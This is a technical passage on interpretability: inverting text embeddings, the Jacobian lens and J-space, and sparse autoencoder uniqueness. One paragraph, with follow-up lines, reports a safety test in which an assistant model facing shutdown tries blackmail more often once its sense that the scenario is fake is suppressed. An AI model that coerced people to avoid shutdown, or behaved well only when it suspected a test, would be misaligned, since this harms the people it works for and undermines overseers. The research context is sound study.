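If SONAR's embedding were an average of fixed token vectors, the two shifts would both equal the *cat* vector minus the *dog* vector, divided by five, because everything else cancels in the subtraction. They would still be the same if each token had a different vector for each position. But the shifts have different effects when added to the same embedding, so they must be different vectors. This implies that the first *dog* influences how the encoder represents the fourth token, so the embedding is not a sum of separate contributions from the tokens.

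A related experiment moved a word to the right. Adding the difference between the embeddings of "x x dog x x x" and "x dog x x x x" to the embedding of "x cat x x x x" gave "x x cat x x x", but the shift worked only with the filler token used to compute it. An attempt to change *bit* to *apple* in "dog a bit dog b" also failed. The decoder instead produced "dog a likes dog b", which has a verb where the grammar requires one.

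Analogies between whole sentences were unreliable too. In an informal trial of four analogies, one started with the embedding of "A king is a male monarch", added that of "A bachelorette is an unmarried woman" and subtracted that of "A bachelor is an unmarried man". The expected result was the matching sentence about a queen, but the decoder returned "A kingwoman is a male monarch". Only one of the four analogies gave exactly the expected sentence.

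The experimenters also compared about 300 English sentences with their Spanish translations. The two embeddings in each pair were close, and they differed by nearly the same vector in every pair. Moving an English embedding along this vector to the Spanish side did not change the decoded text. Two different embeddings can therefore yield the same text, although their linear decompositions would have to differ.

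These experiments were quick and covered few cases. The experimenters tested token shifts on a handful of short, artificial sentences and did not measure how often a shift works. The translation test used one language pair and sentences written by a language model. A single reliable case is enough to show that the embedding is not a plain sum, but the experiments don't establish how SONAR represents words in general.

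### Training a model to invert embeddings

Most embedding models don't come with a decoder, but researchers can train one. The best-known example is vec2text, from 2023. It produces a first guess at the text, embeds the guess with the original model, and revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the target, repeating this correction several times. No step requires writing the embedding as a sum of token vectors.

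Vec2text recovered 60% of 32-token texts exactly from their 1,536-dimensional embeddings, which came from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The rate fell to 8% for texts of up to 128 tokens. Many of the inexact results were close to the original text. The BLEU score, which measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, was 83 for the short texts and 55 for the longer ones.

A decoder can also work with embeddings from a model it was not trained on. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2023), the speaker, Lee, used a trained linear adapter to convert embeddings from the same OpenAI model and passed them to his own decoder. The output was less faithful than when the decoder used its own model's embeddings, but it preserved details such as the word "Diaspora" and the form of a quoted book title. Because the adapter is linear, at least part of the difference between the two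 embedding spaces is a change of coordinates.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues looked for the most text a language model can produce from one vector. They left the model unchanged and adjusted the vector until the model, given only that vector, reproduced a chosen text token by token. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this worked without errors for texts of up to 1,568 tokens.

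The procedure optimizes a new vector for every text rather than computing it with an encoder, and nothing in the procedure pushes that vector towards the vectors of the text's tokens. The result shows how much information a decoder can extract from a vector, but ordinary text embeddings don't necessarily contain that much.

The optimized vector isn't unique either. At each step, the model outputs the most probable token. If there are no ties, a small enough change to the vector leaves the most probable token at every step the same, so a whole region around the vector produces the same text.

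### How many tokens fit into 1,024 numbers

A computer stores each coordinate with a fixed number of bits. With 16 bits per coordinate, a vector of 1,024 coordinates has

1,024 × 16 = 16,384 bits.

Specifying one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes log₂(50,257) ≈ 15.62 bits. A 16,384-bit vector therefore has enough possible values to represent every text of up to about 16,384 / 15.62 ≈ 1,049 tokens uniquely. There are more texts of 1,050 tokens than possible vectors, so some of these texts must share a vector, whatever encoder and decoder are used.

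If order doesn't matter, the limit is higher, because there are far fewer bags than ordered texts of the same length. The same 16,384 bits are enough to distinguish all bags of about 2,940 tokens.

Both figures assume that every sequence of tokens is equally likely. In ordinary text, the earlier tokens make some continuations much more likely than others, and a decoder that is also a language model can use this. If it needed an average of 4 bits in addition to the earlier tokens to identify each token, 16,384 bits would be enough for about 4,100 tokens. It could decode typical sequences of that length, but not every sequence.

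A model can guess part of a novel without any help, so the length of the text it reproduces overstates what the vector contributes. Kuratov and colleagues measure that contribution by comparing how well the model predicts each text's tokens with and without the vector. For random sequences of words, which the model can't predict on its own, the contribution is nearly the same as the length reproduced.

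In experiments, whether a model could reproduce a text depended mainly on the text's total unpredictability in bits, not its length. Each model reproduced texts below a certain threshold without errors. The thresholds were similar for old books, for fan fiction published after the models' training, and, in all but the smallest model family, for random words. The fan fiction matters because the models could have memorized some of the books.

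The models used only 10% to 30% of the maximum capacity calculated by counting bits. Capacity grows in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, and Llama-3.1-8B reproduced *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, from 128 vectors.

Capacity also falls if the decoder has to tolerate errors in the vector. In informal tests, SONAR's decoding started to break down when the experimenters added random noise of about half the embedding's length, although this depended on the text. One can turn this into a rough estimate with Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. For embeddings of length 1 and noise of length 0.5, it gives

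(1,024 / 2) × log₂(1 + 1 / 0.5²) ≈ 1,189 bits,

which is enough for about 76 arbitrary tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary. The precision of the stored numbers would allow almost 14 times as many. An embedding with this much tolerance for noise uses most of its space to keep texts apart, which leaves less room for details.

### Whether different texts have different embeddings

A text is identifiable from its embedding only if no other text has the same embedding. A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. A plain sum of token vectors is injective on bags for almost all choices of token vectors, but it is not injective on texts.

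A similar argument applies to neural networks that represent word order. The difference between the embeddings of two different texts is a function of the network's parameters. If the network consists of analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point, this difference is analytic too. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero. So if at least one setting of the parameters gives the two texts different embeddings, randomly chosen parameters do so with probability 1. If every pair of texts has such a setting, then, as with bags of tokens, randomly chosen parameters give all texts different embeddings with probability 1.

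Trained parameters result from random starting values and many training steps, so the argument also requires that training doesn't move them into the exceptional set. Some networks contain functions with sharp corners, which are not analytic. The argument also applies to exact real numbers. With 16 bits per coordinate, some long texts must share an embedding, as the count above shows, and shorter texts can have embeddings that differ by less than the rounding error.

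Injectivity also doesn't provide a practical way to find the text. There are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens, too many to embed and compare. The search is much easier with an activation from every position of a model that reads from left to right. The first activation depends only on the first token, so one can try all 50,257 candidates and keep the one that matches. The second depends only on the first two tokens, so once the first is known, one can find the second the same way, and so on. Twenty tokens then require at most about a million attempts. A pooled embedding doesn't allow this because it combines the activations from all positions into one vector.

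### What the decoder adds

A decoder can return the right text even though Dx = e has infinitely many solutions. Its output is always a sequence of tokens, which rules out almost all of those solutions. The decoder also uses information from its training that is not in the embedding or in D. It has learned which texts go with which embeddings, including the effects of context, and which texts are likely.

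Knowledge of which texts are likely can supply word order even when the embedding contains none. Fillmore (2008) describes a simple procedure that rebuilds a document from its bag of words. At each step, it picks the remaining word that has the highest probability under a language model, given the previous four words. Given *bites*, *dog* and *man*, such a procedure would probably write "dog bites man", which is wrong if the source was "man bites dog". Fillmore used the procedure as a baseline for a more thorough search.

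Errors of this kind are hard to notice because the output reads well. In one trial, SONAR turned "jam an unlimited amount of data" into "encode an infinite amount of data", which keeps the meaning but not the words. A smaller 2023 model with the same number of dimensions did worse, turning a paragraph about embeddings of "dimension 1024" into text about "1025 pixels". Neither output shows which words came from the embedding and which the decoder filled in because they were likely.

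When the original encoder is available, the decoded text can be checked by re-embedding it and comparing the result with the original embedding. If the encoder is injective, an exact match proves that the text is right. A close match is also informative if other plausible texts have clearly different embeddings. This check works for embeddings that came from a text. An edited or averaged vector may not be the embedding of any text, but the decoder will still return a text for it.

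## Reading a model's activations as a sparse sum of token vectors

An activation from the middle of a language model has no source text to check a word list against. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes such activations with short sums of token vectors and tests whether the model uses them. One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word *spider* appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the middle layers. Swapping the vector for *spider* with the one for *ant* changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

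### The Jacobian lens

A small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at position t and at every later position t′. The effect is approximately linear in the change, so a d × d matrix of partial derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes it.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the use it makes of that word in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

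J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts.

The output table W_U converts a final activation into token scores, so the product W_U J_ℓ converts a small change at layer ℓ into an approximate change in those scores. Each row of this product is the J-lens vector for one token, and these vectors are the columns of the dictionary D. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes each one as the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest, averaged over contexts.

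The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that later layers pass every change on unaltered. This assumption is nearly true at the end of the model, where the logit lens and J-lens vectors for the same token have cosines close to 1. In the first third of the layers, the cosines are near zero. Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate word, such as *spider*. The J-lens ranked the intermediate words higher on every set, though only slightly on two.

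The basic readout ranks tokens by score. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a token's score as the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation, divided by a positive number that is the same for every token. As with the logit lens, these scores are not the weights in a sum of token vectors.

### What the lens leaves undetermined

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that decompositions over the J-lens vectors aren't unique, and averaging over more prompts can't change this. The dictionary at layer ℓ is J_ℓᵀW_Uᵀ, so a list of weights x has a sum of zero when

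J_ℓᵀ(W_Uᵀx) = 0.

If J_ℓ is invertible, this happens exactly when W_Uᵀx = 0, so the null space and spark are the same as those of the output table. If J_ℓ is not invertible, the null space is larger. The J-lens can give better token vectors than the logit lens, but it never leaves fewer exact decompositions.

The cosines between token vectors do change. Suppose two tokens have the perpendicular output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and J_ℓ triples the first coordinate and leaves the second as it is. The J-lens vectors are then (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives the general form:

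v_q = σ₁⟨u₁, w_q⟩r₁ + σ₂⟨u₂, w_q⟩r₂ + …

Here w_q is the output vector of token q, the r's are perpendicular directions at layer ℓ, the u's are the matching directions at the final layer, and each σ is the factor by which J_ℓ amplifies one direction. If a few of these factors are much larger than the others, all J-lens vectors point more towards the same few directions and are harder to tell apart. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) also find in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the Jacobian's strength is concentrated rather than evenly spread.

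The effect is strongest in the early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens vectors occupy only a small part of the space. About a third of the way through the model, the vectors spread out to fill most of the space. The researchers' main results come from the layers between that point and the last few.

### The J-space

To get a short list, Gurnee and colleagues allow only sums of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and they call the set of all such sums the J-space. They usually set k to 25 or less, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the activation minus that component. They approximate the component with gradient pursuit, the greedy method that adjusts all selected weights after adding each token.

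Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones. With GPT-2's vocabulary and k = 25, there would be about 2 × 10^92 of them. A single cone has exactly one point nearest to a given activation, because if there were two, the point halfway between them would also lie in the cone and would be nearer. In a union of cones, the halfway point may lie in none of them, so an activation can have more than one nearest point.

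The invented vocabulary of *ocean* (3, 1), *winter* (1, 3), *ship* (4, 0) and *ice* (0, 4) shows this with k = 1. The nearest points to (4, 4) that use only one word are (4.8, 1.6), a multiple of *ocean*, and (1.6, 4.8), a multiple of *winter*. The point halfway between them, (3.2, 3.2), is nearer to (4, 4) but requires two words.

Exact ties like this are rare, but near a tie, a small change in the embedding can change which token vector fits best. The embedding (4.01, 4) is nearest to a multiple of *ocean*, and (4, 4.01) is nearest to a multiple of *winter*. The embeddings are 0.014 apart, but these multiples are about 4.5 apart.

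Even when the nearest point, and therefore the component, is unique, several lists of words can produce it. With k = 2, the point nearest to (4, 4) is (4, 4) itself, and four of the six pairs of words reach it with non-negative weights.

The formal definition in the appendix of *Verbalizable Representations* differs slightly from the one in the main text. It describes cones, but its formula uses spans, which also allow negative weights:

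F = the union of span{vᵢ : i in S} over all sets S of k tokens.

The distance d_F(x) from an activation x to F is the length of the shortest remainder any such set leaves. If weights can be negative, the other two pairs of words also have a weighted sum equal to (4, 4).

Gurnee and colleagues use this distance to compare J-spaces built from different dictionaries. Two spaces F and G are close if d_F(x) and d_G(x) are nearly equal for the activations the model actually produces. This comparison doesn't depend on which words are in the dictionaries. In the invented model with k = 2, the dictionaries {*ocean*, *winter*} and {*ship*, *ice*} each span the plane, so the distance between the two spaces is zero even though their descriptions have no words in common.

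Other researchers use the term "J-space" differently. For example, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it for the range of layers in which the lens works best.

### How many vectors are active

To choose k, the number of active vectors, Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to the sum one at a time and recorded how much each improved the fit. They then did the same with an equal number of random directions, and set k at the point where another J-lens vector improved the fit less than another random direction did. The median k was about 25 in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero in the first third of the layers.

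With that many vectors, the sums explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activations' variance than the random directions did. The comparison matters because a large dictionary fits any vector to some extent by chance. The 25 best-matching vectors out of 50,257 random ones would account for about a quarter of an arbitrary vector's squared length in 1,024 dimensions, and about 4% in 8,192 dimensions.

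The control shows that the lists as a whole fit better than chance, but a list of 25 words could still contain some that the search selected by accident.

Choosing between similar words is also harder when the sum explains only a small share of the variance. Suppose 25 perpendicular vectors each account for 0.4% of an activation's squared length, or 10% together. Replacing one of them with a word at cosine 0.8 to it that is otherwise unrelated to the activation raises the unexplained share only from 90% to 90.14%. The guarantees for exact short sums don't apply when the remainder is this large.

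The number of active vectors does not measure the number of ideas. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which of those words ranked in the top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared across the middle layers combined, but only one or two at any single layer. When all 80 belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. After *shark* alone, the readout contained *whale*, *fish* and *submarine*.

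Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the category through the group of vectors that belong to it. If so, another sea animal might describe the activation just as well as *whale*, and the presence of *whale* on the list does not mean that the model is representing a whale specifically.

### Swapping the two parts

A component that explains so little variance could be unimportant to the model. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each of many concepts without using the J-lens. They prompted the model with "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into a J-space component with k = 16 and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

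In the test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, the experimenters swapped the item's vector for that of another item outside the model's ten most likely answers. They did this with the pure J-lens vectors, with the J-space components and with the remainders. A trial succeeded if the new item reached the top five.

A second test used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the spider question. Each intermediate's vector was the average activation over prompts that implied it in different ways, minus the average over all intermediates. With k = 25, the J-space component explained about 10–15% of that vector's variance. In this test, a trial succeeded only if the answer matching the new intermediate became the model's top-ranked answer.

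| What was exchanged | Naming an item: new item in top five | Intermediate step: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space components | 59% | 61% |
| Remainders | 5% | 28% |
| Remainders, with J-space coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The remainder might act indirectly, if later layers detect the concept in it and write the concept back into the J-space. Holding the relevant J-space coordinates fixed blocks this route, and doing so removed most or all of the remainder's effect (last row).

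In the naming test, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same length. A component with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the concept vector's length, so rescaling enlarges it roughly four times relative to the remainder. The test therefore compares the effects of the two directions at equal strength, not how much each contributes in an ordinary run of the model.

The naming test also favours the J-lens, because the lens picks out directions that make the model say particular words, and the test measures whether the model says them. The second test is stronger evidence because it measures whether the model says a different word from the one exchanged, such as "6" rather than *ant*. An *ant* vector could still contain a little of "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also compared where in the model the exchanges took effect. Exchanging intermediates such as *ant* took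 effect about 17% earlier in the model than exchanging answers such as "6", which suggests that the model used the intermediate to compute the answer.

### From the component to its words

The experiments support the claim that the J-space component as a whole affects what these models report and conclude. They provide much less evidence about the 16 or 25 words on its list, because an intervention on the component adds or removes only a single vector, the weighted sum. A different list with the same sum would change the activation in the same way and have the same success rate. In the invented model, removing "ocean, winter" from an activation and removing "ship, ice" both subtract (4, 4), so no measurement of the model's behaviour could distinguish the two.

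Interventions on single J-lens vectors are more specific. To replace *spider* with *ant*, the method finds the weighted sum of the two vectors that is closest to the activation, swaps the two weights, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Across 50 questions with an intermediate step, this swap put the intended answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

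The weight this method assigns to a word can depend on the other word in the pair. For the activation (4, 4), *ocean* has a weight of 1 when paired with *winter*, 4/3 with *ice*, and 4 with *ship*. The dependence is weak if the two words' vectors are nearly perpendicular, but the vectors for words from the same category, such as two animals, may not be.

A successful swap shows that the *spider* direction matters to the answer, but a neighbouring direction might work as well or better. Gurnee and colleagues report signs of this. At the first of the middle layers, some directions found by a sparse autoencoder were amplified by later parts of the model even more strongly than J-lens vectors were. The researchers take this as evidence that the J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

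An auditor can sometimes learn enough from a group of related words without knowing which one is the best label. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an office assistant that learns it will be shut down and finds material for blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions of 28 tokens related to artificial situations, including "fake", "fak", "faker" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. An auditor can conclude that directions related to fakeness restrained the model, whether "fake" or "fictional" is the better label. The 28 tokens came from the rankings, so the result doesn't depend on any sparse decomposition being correct.

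### Other recipes and other vocabularies

Gurnee and colleagues varied how they computed the lens. They measured effects at the final layer or the one before it, included or excluded effects on later tokens, held the model's attention patterns fixed, and replaced the mean over prompts with the median. The variants performed similarly at finding known intermediate words. Lenses based on far fewer prompts also performed similarly, and ten prompts were enough to outperform the logit lens.

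*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports similar stability for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes text and images. The geometry of its token directions across layers was nearly the same with 100 prompts as with 1,000. Both results suggest that the lens is stable, but neither measures whether two recipes produce the same sparse list for the same activation. This matters in practice because a single model can have several published lenses. For example, the Hugging Face collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides two matched versions for each of eight models, the second of which traces effects back through the network in a modified way.

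The vocabulary also limits the possible descriptions. The J-lens has no vector for "prompt injection", so the concept appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises a related problem with word fragments. If the lens shows only "photo", a reader can't tell whether the concept is photoperiodism or something else that starts the same way.

To include longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average over all words, and corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot in general. At one position in the blackmail scenario, the J-lens ranked the fragments "black" and "ext" highest, while the template lens ranked "blackmail"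 highest.

A further extension, the "oracle lens", trains a model to propose phrases whose vectors, summed with non-negative weights, reconstruct as much of the activation as possible. In the same scenario, its ten phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". On Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight, so the figure is not comparable with the 10% for single tokens. These extensions give richer descriptions, but they also enlarge the dictionary, which can only add to the possible decompositions.

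Gurnee and colleagues name two further limitations. Some top tokens make no sense to a reader, and the researchers don't know whether these tokens are noise or content that nobody has recognized. The sum also doesn't record how its tokens are related, though a reader can guess how *spider*, *legs* and *eight*, for example, belong together.

### Replications and objections

Outsiders can't rerun the main experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not release the models' weights, but they can apply the method to open models using code that Gurnee and colleagues published. The developer of *JLence* reimplemented the lens and its experiments on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The developer also checked the Jacobian by changing activations slightly and measuring the effects, which matched the Jacobian's predictions to within 1–2%. This confirms that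 the Jacobian is correct, but not that the words describe the activations well.

*J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a forum post on LessWrong, reports a negative result. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and left open whether smaller models have a comparable J-space, or any at all. The failure on GPT-2 therefore limits the method's scope more than it contradicts the results on Claude.

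*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the J-space captures something significant inside models, but warns that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the fact. Gurnee and colleagues concede part of this, calling their choice of where the middle layers end "somewhat post-hoc" and saying they have no principled definition of the boundary.

The two ways of reading the lens can also give different results. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both, describing a direction by a sparse sum from gradient pursuit and by the tokens with the highest and lowest dot products. Theory gives a reason to prefer the sparse sum when many features are active. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square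 of the number of active features to read back every combination of them. Sparse optimization can succeed with a number of dimensions that grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared the two readings. A concept's weight in the sparse sum had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with its position in the lens readout, and the weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. Many zeros are unavoidable because the sum can include only a few dozen tokens from the whole vocabulary, and these zeros lower the correlation. Still, whether a concept counts as "in the J-space" can depend on which reading a researcher uses, so the paper uses the term "visibility" for the lens ranking.

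*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests for the missing relations between words. It splits activations of Gemma and Qwen models with matching pursuit and trains probes (simple classifiers) on the J-space component. The paper's replication check passed on all three models, but the highest-weighted words were tokenizer noise and grammatical terms such as *noun*, *pronoun* and *Passive*.

The probes generally did worse on the J-space component than on a random subspace of the same size. With the best settings, accuracy reached 0.645 for the J-space and between 0.678 and 0.724 for the random subspace. At one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the two were tied. This fits with what Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, that the J-space is a flat collection of concepts. It is also a reason not to use probe accuracy to defend a word list, because random directions with no words attached can score higher.

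*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct counterexample. It tests whether Llama-3.1-8B adopts a value shown to it in an arithmetic task, by exchanging parts of the activations between runs in which the model adopted the value and runs in which it didn't. Exchanging the whole activation lowered the acceptance rate from 0.467 to zero. Exchanging only the remainder left after a J-lens decomposition of up to 25 vectors had the same effect, which is the reverse of the pattern in Claude.

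Gurnee and colleagues found that models do some routine processing outside the J-space, and the arithmetic result may be another case of this. In their experiments, swapping one country for another redirected the answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words never did at normal strength. However, they say they can't predict which tasks use the J-space, so processing outside it could be used to explain almost any counterexample.

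*Evidence Integration* also split the same activations with a sparse autoencoder, and the effect was no longer confined to one part. Exchanging either the autoencoder's sum or its remainder was enough to lower acceptance to between 0.07 and 0.12. The two reductions add up to more than the full effect, so the effect can't be divided between the two parts. So even for the same model and task, whether the relevant information lies inside or outside the sparse sum depends on the dictionary.

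## Decompositions whose vectors are learned from data

A token table or a J-lens supplies the vectors in D before the decomposition starts, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from a large collection of activations. The learned vectors can represent concepts that have no token, but both D and x in e = Dx are then unknown. Two analysts with the same activations can therefore disagree about which vectors belong in D and which of them make up a given activation.

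### Two unknowns instead of one

Suppose a dictionary of two vectors has to represent the embeddings (3, 1), (6, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 6). If each embedding may use only one vector, the two vectors must lie along (3, 1) and (1, 3). If each embedding may use both, any two non-parallel vectors work, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without a limit on its size, the dictionary could also contain every embedding, each used with weight 1. The data can determine the dictionary only if there are limits on both its size and the number of vectors each embedding may use.

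Two ambiguities always remain. The columns of D can be in any order, and doubling a column while halving its weights leaves every sum unchanged. More generally, Dx = (DM)(M⁻¹x) for any invertible matrix M, but most choices of M turn an x with few nonzero weights into one with many. Only reordering and rescaling keep the number of nonzero weights the same for every x.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

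An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes the weights from an activation e, and a decoder, which adds up the dictionary vectors with those weights:

x = σ(We + b)

ê = Dx + b′

The function σ sets negative values and most small ones to zero, so x is sparse and has no negative entries. Training adjusts W, b, D and b′ to minimize the average over many activations of

‖e − ê‖² + λS(x).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and S penalizes lists that aren't sparse. In the oldest design, S is the L1 norm. The newer TopK design drops the penalty and instead uses a σ that keeps only the k largest values. Researchers usually set the length of every column of D to 1, which fixes the scale. They call each column, together with the matching row of W, a latent or a feature.

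A trained SAE returns exactly one list for each activation. Its encoder scores every feature in a single step and discards the low scores, without searching for the best list. This resembles ranking by inner product, except that the scoring vectors (the rows of W) can differ from the vectors that are summed.

### When the data determine the dictionary

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that every embedding is an exact weighted sum of at most k out of m dictionary vectors, and that no two different k-term combinations have the same sum, so the spark is above 2k. They show that, for a suitable set of k × C(m, k)² embeddings, any other dictionary of m vectors that gives exact k-term decompositions has the same vectors and the same weights, up to order and scale. Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k vectors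 out of m.

For k = 1, the data contain one multiple of each of the m vectors. Each data point must also be a multiple of some vector in the other dictionary. No two data points can be multiples of the same vector there, because they would then be parallel and the original dictionary's spark would be 2. The vectors in the two dictionaries therefore match one to one.

For larger k, the data contain k × C(m, k) embeddings for every set of k vectors. The rival dictionary has only C(m, k) sets of this size, so one of them must produce at least k of those embeddings. Hillar and Sommer choose the weights so that any k embeddings from the same set span its k-dimensional subspace, and the rival set must therefore span it too. Intersecting these subspaces then isolates single vectors. For example, the plane of a and b meets the plane of a and c only in the line through a.

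An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), as Hillar and Sommer restate it, needs only (k + 1) × C(m, k) embeddings. But it assumes that the rival dictionary also satisfies the spark condition and that both dictionaries use every possible set of exactly k vectors. An analyst can't check these assumptions for a rival dictionary that nobody has found.

These sample sizes are impractically large. With 131,072 vectors and 64 terms, the smaller of the two is about 10^240. They are sufficient but not necessary, and Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that far fewer different combinations of vectors are enough. For example, suppose 100 vectors are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid, and only vectors from the same row or the same column are combined. These 20 sets are enough to identify all 100 vectors, because each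 vector is the only one in both its row and its column. The theorem still requires more than 10^14 embeddings per set.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise and for a wrong guess about the dictionary's size. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered vectors is at most proportional to it. In the grid example, an analyst who allows 105 vectors instead of 100 still recovers at least 95 of the originals.

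Trained SAEs may violate these assumptions. They leave part of each activation unexplained, and nobody knows the right number of vectors or terms for a language model. Some concepts always occur together, so the data can't separate them. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) also point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs often learn both a vector and its near-opposite, because weights can't be negative. If the two were exactly opposite, the spark would be 2, and even one-term lists would not be unique once negative weights are allowed.

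### What changes with the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random values of W and D from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on activations of the small language model Pythia-160M. Both received the same data in the same order, so only the seed differed.

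They paired each feature of the first SAE with one feature of the second to maximize the average cosine, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features met this test, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B. The test isn't especially strict, since a vector at cosine 0.7 accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

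The share of features unique to one run fell only slowly as runs were added. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries and more active features lowered the overlap between runs, and longer training raised it. Overlap was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. An analyst who had trained only the second SAE would probably not have found the first feature. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the SAE loss where training can stop.

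### Different vectors in the same subspace

A feature that doesn't reappear in other runs may still lie in a subspace that every run learns. If one SAE learns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another learns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the two pairs have no vector in common, but both span the same plane.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder vector whose cosine similarity with its own was at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable (found in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (found in at most 5%). These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used a different model and a stricter matching rule.

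The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable as stable features, to make up for the difference in frequency, and removing the unstable ones still worsened reconstruction and next-token prediction much less.

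The unstable features of each run also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively occupies, was 59–65% of the total, compared with 80–81% for the stable features. The main directions of the unstable features in one run accurately approximated the unstable features of other runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared region can cause instability by building activations from a known dictionary of 100 vectors in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight vectors. SAEs recovered the 80 vectors outside the plane almost perfectly in every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This fits the theory, because vectors in a plane have a spark of at most 3, so lists of eight have no uniqueness guarantee.

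A plane has far fewer dimensions than a space with 60% of GPT-2's dimensions, though, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. More data doesn't remove the instability, as the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens. SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but at similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs.

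### Attempts to make runs agree

Even if two runs learned the same vectors, they could give them different weights. With the vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1), one encoder could return 2a + b for the embedding (2, 1), and another could return a + c. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, with some dictionaries, two encoders can reach the same accuracy while activating different features for some inputs. The researchers therefore measure agreement between the weights separately from agreement between the vectors.

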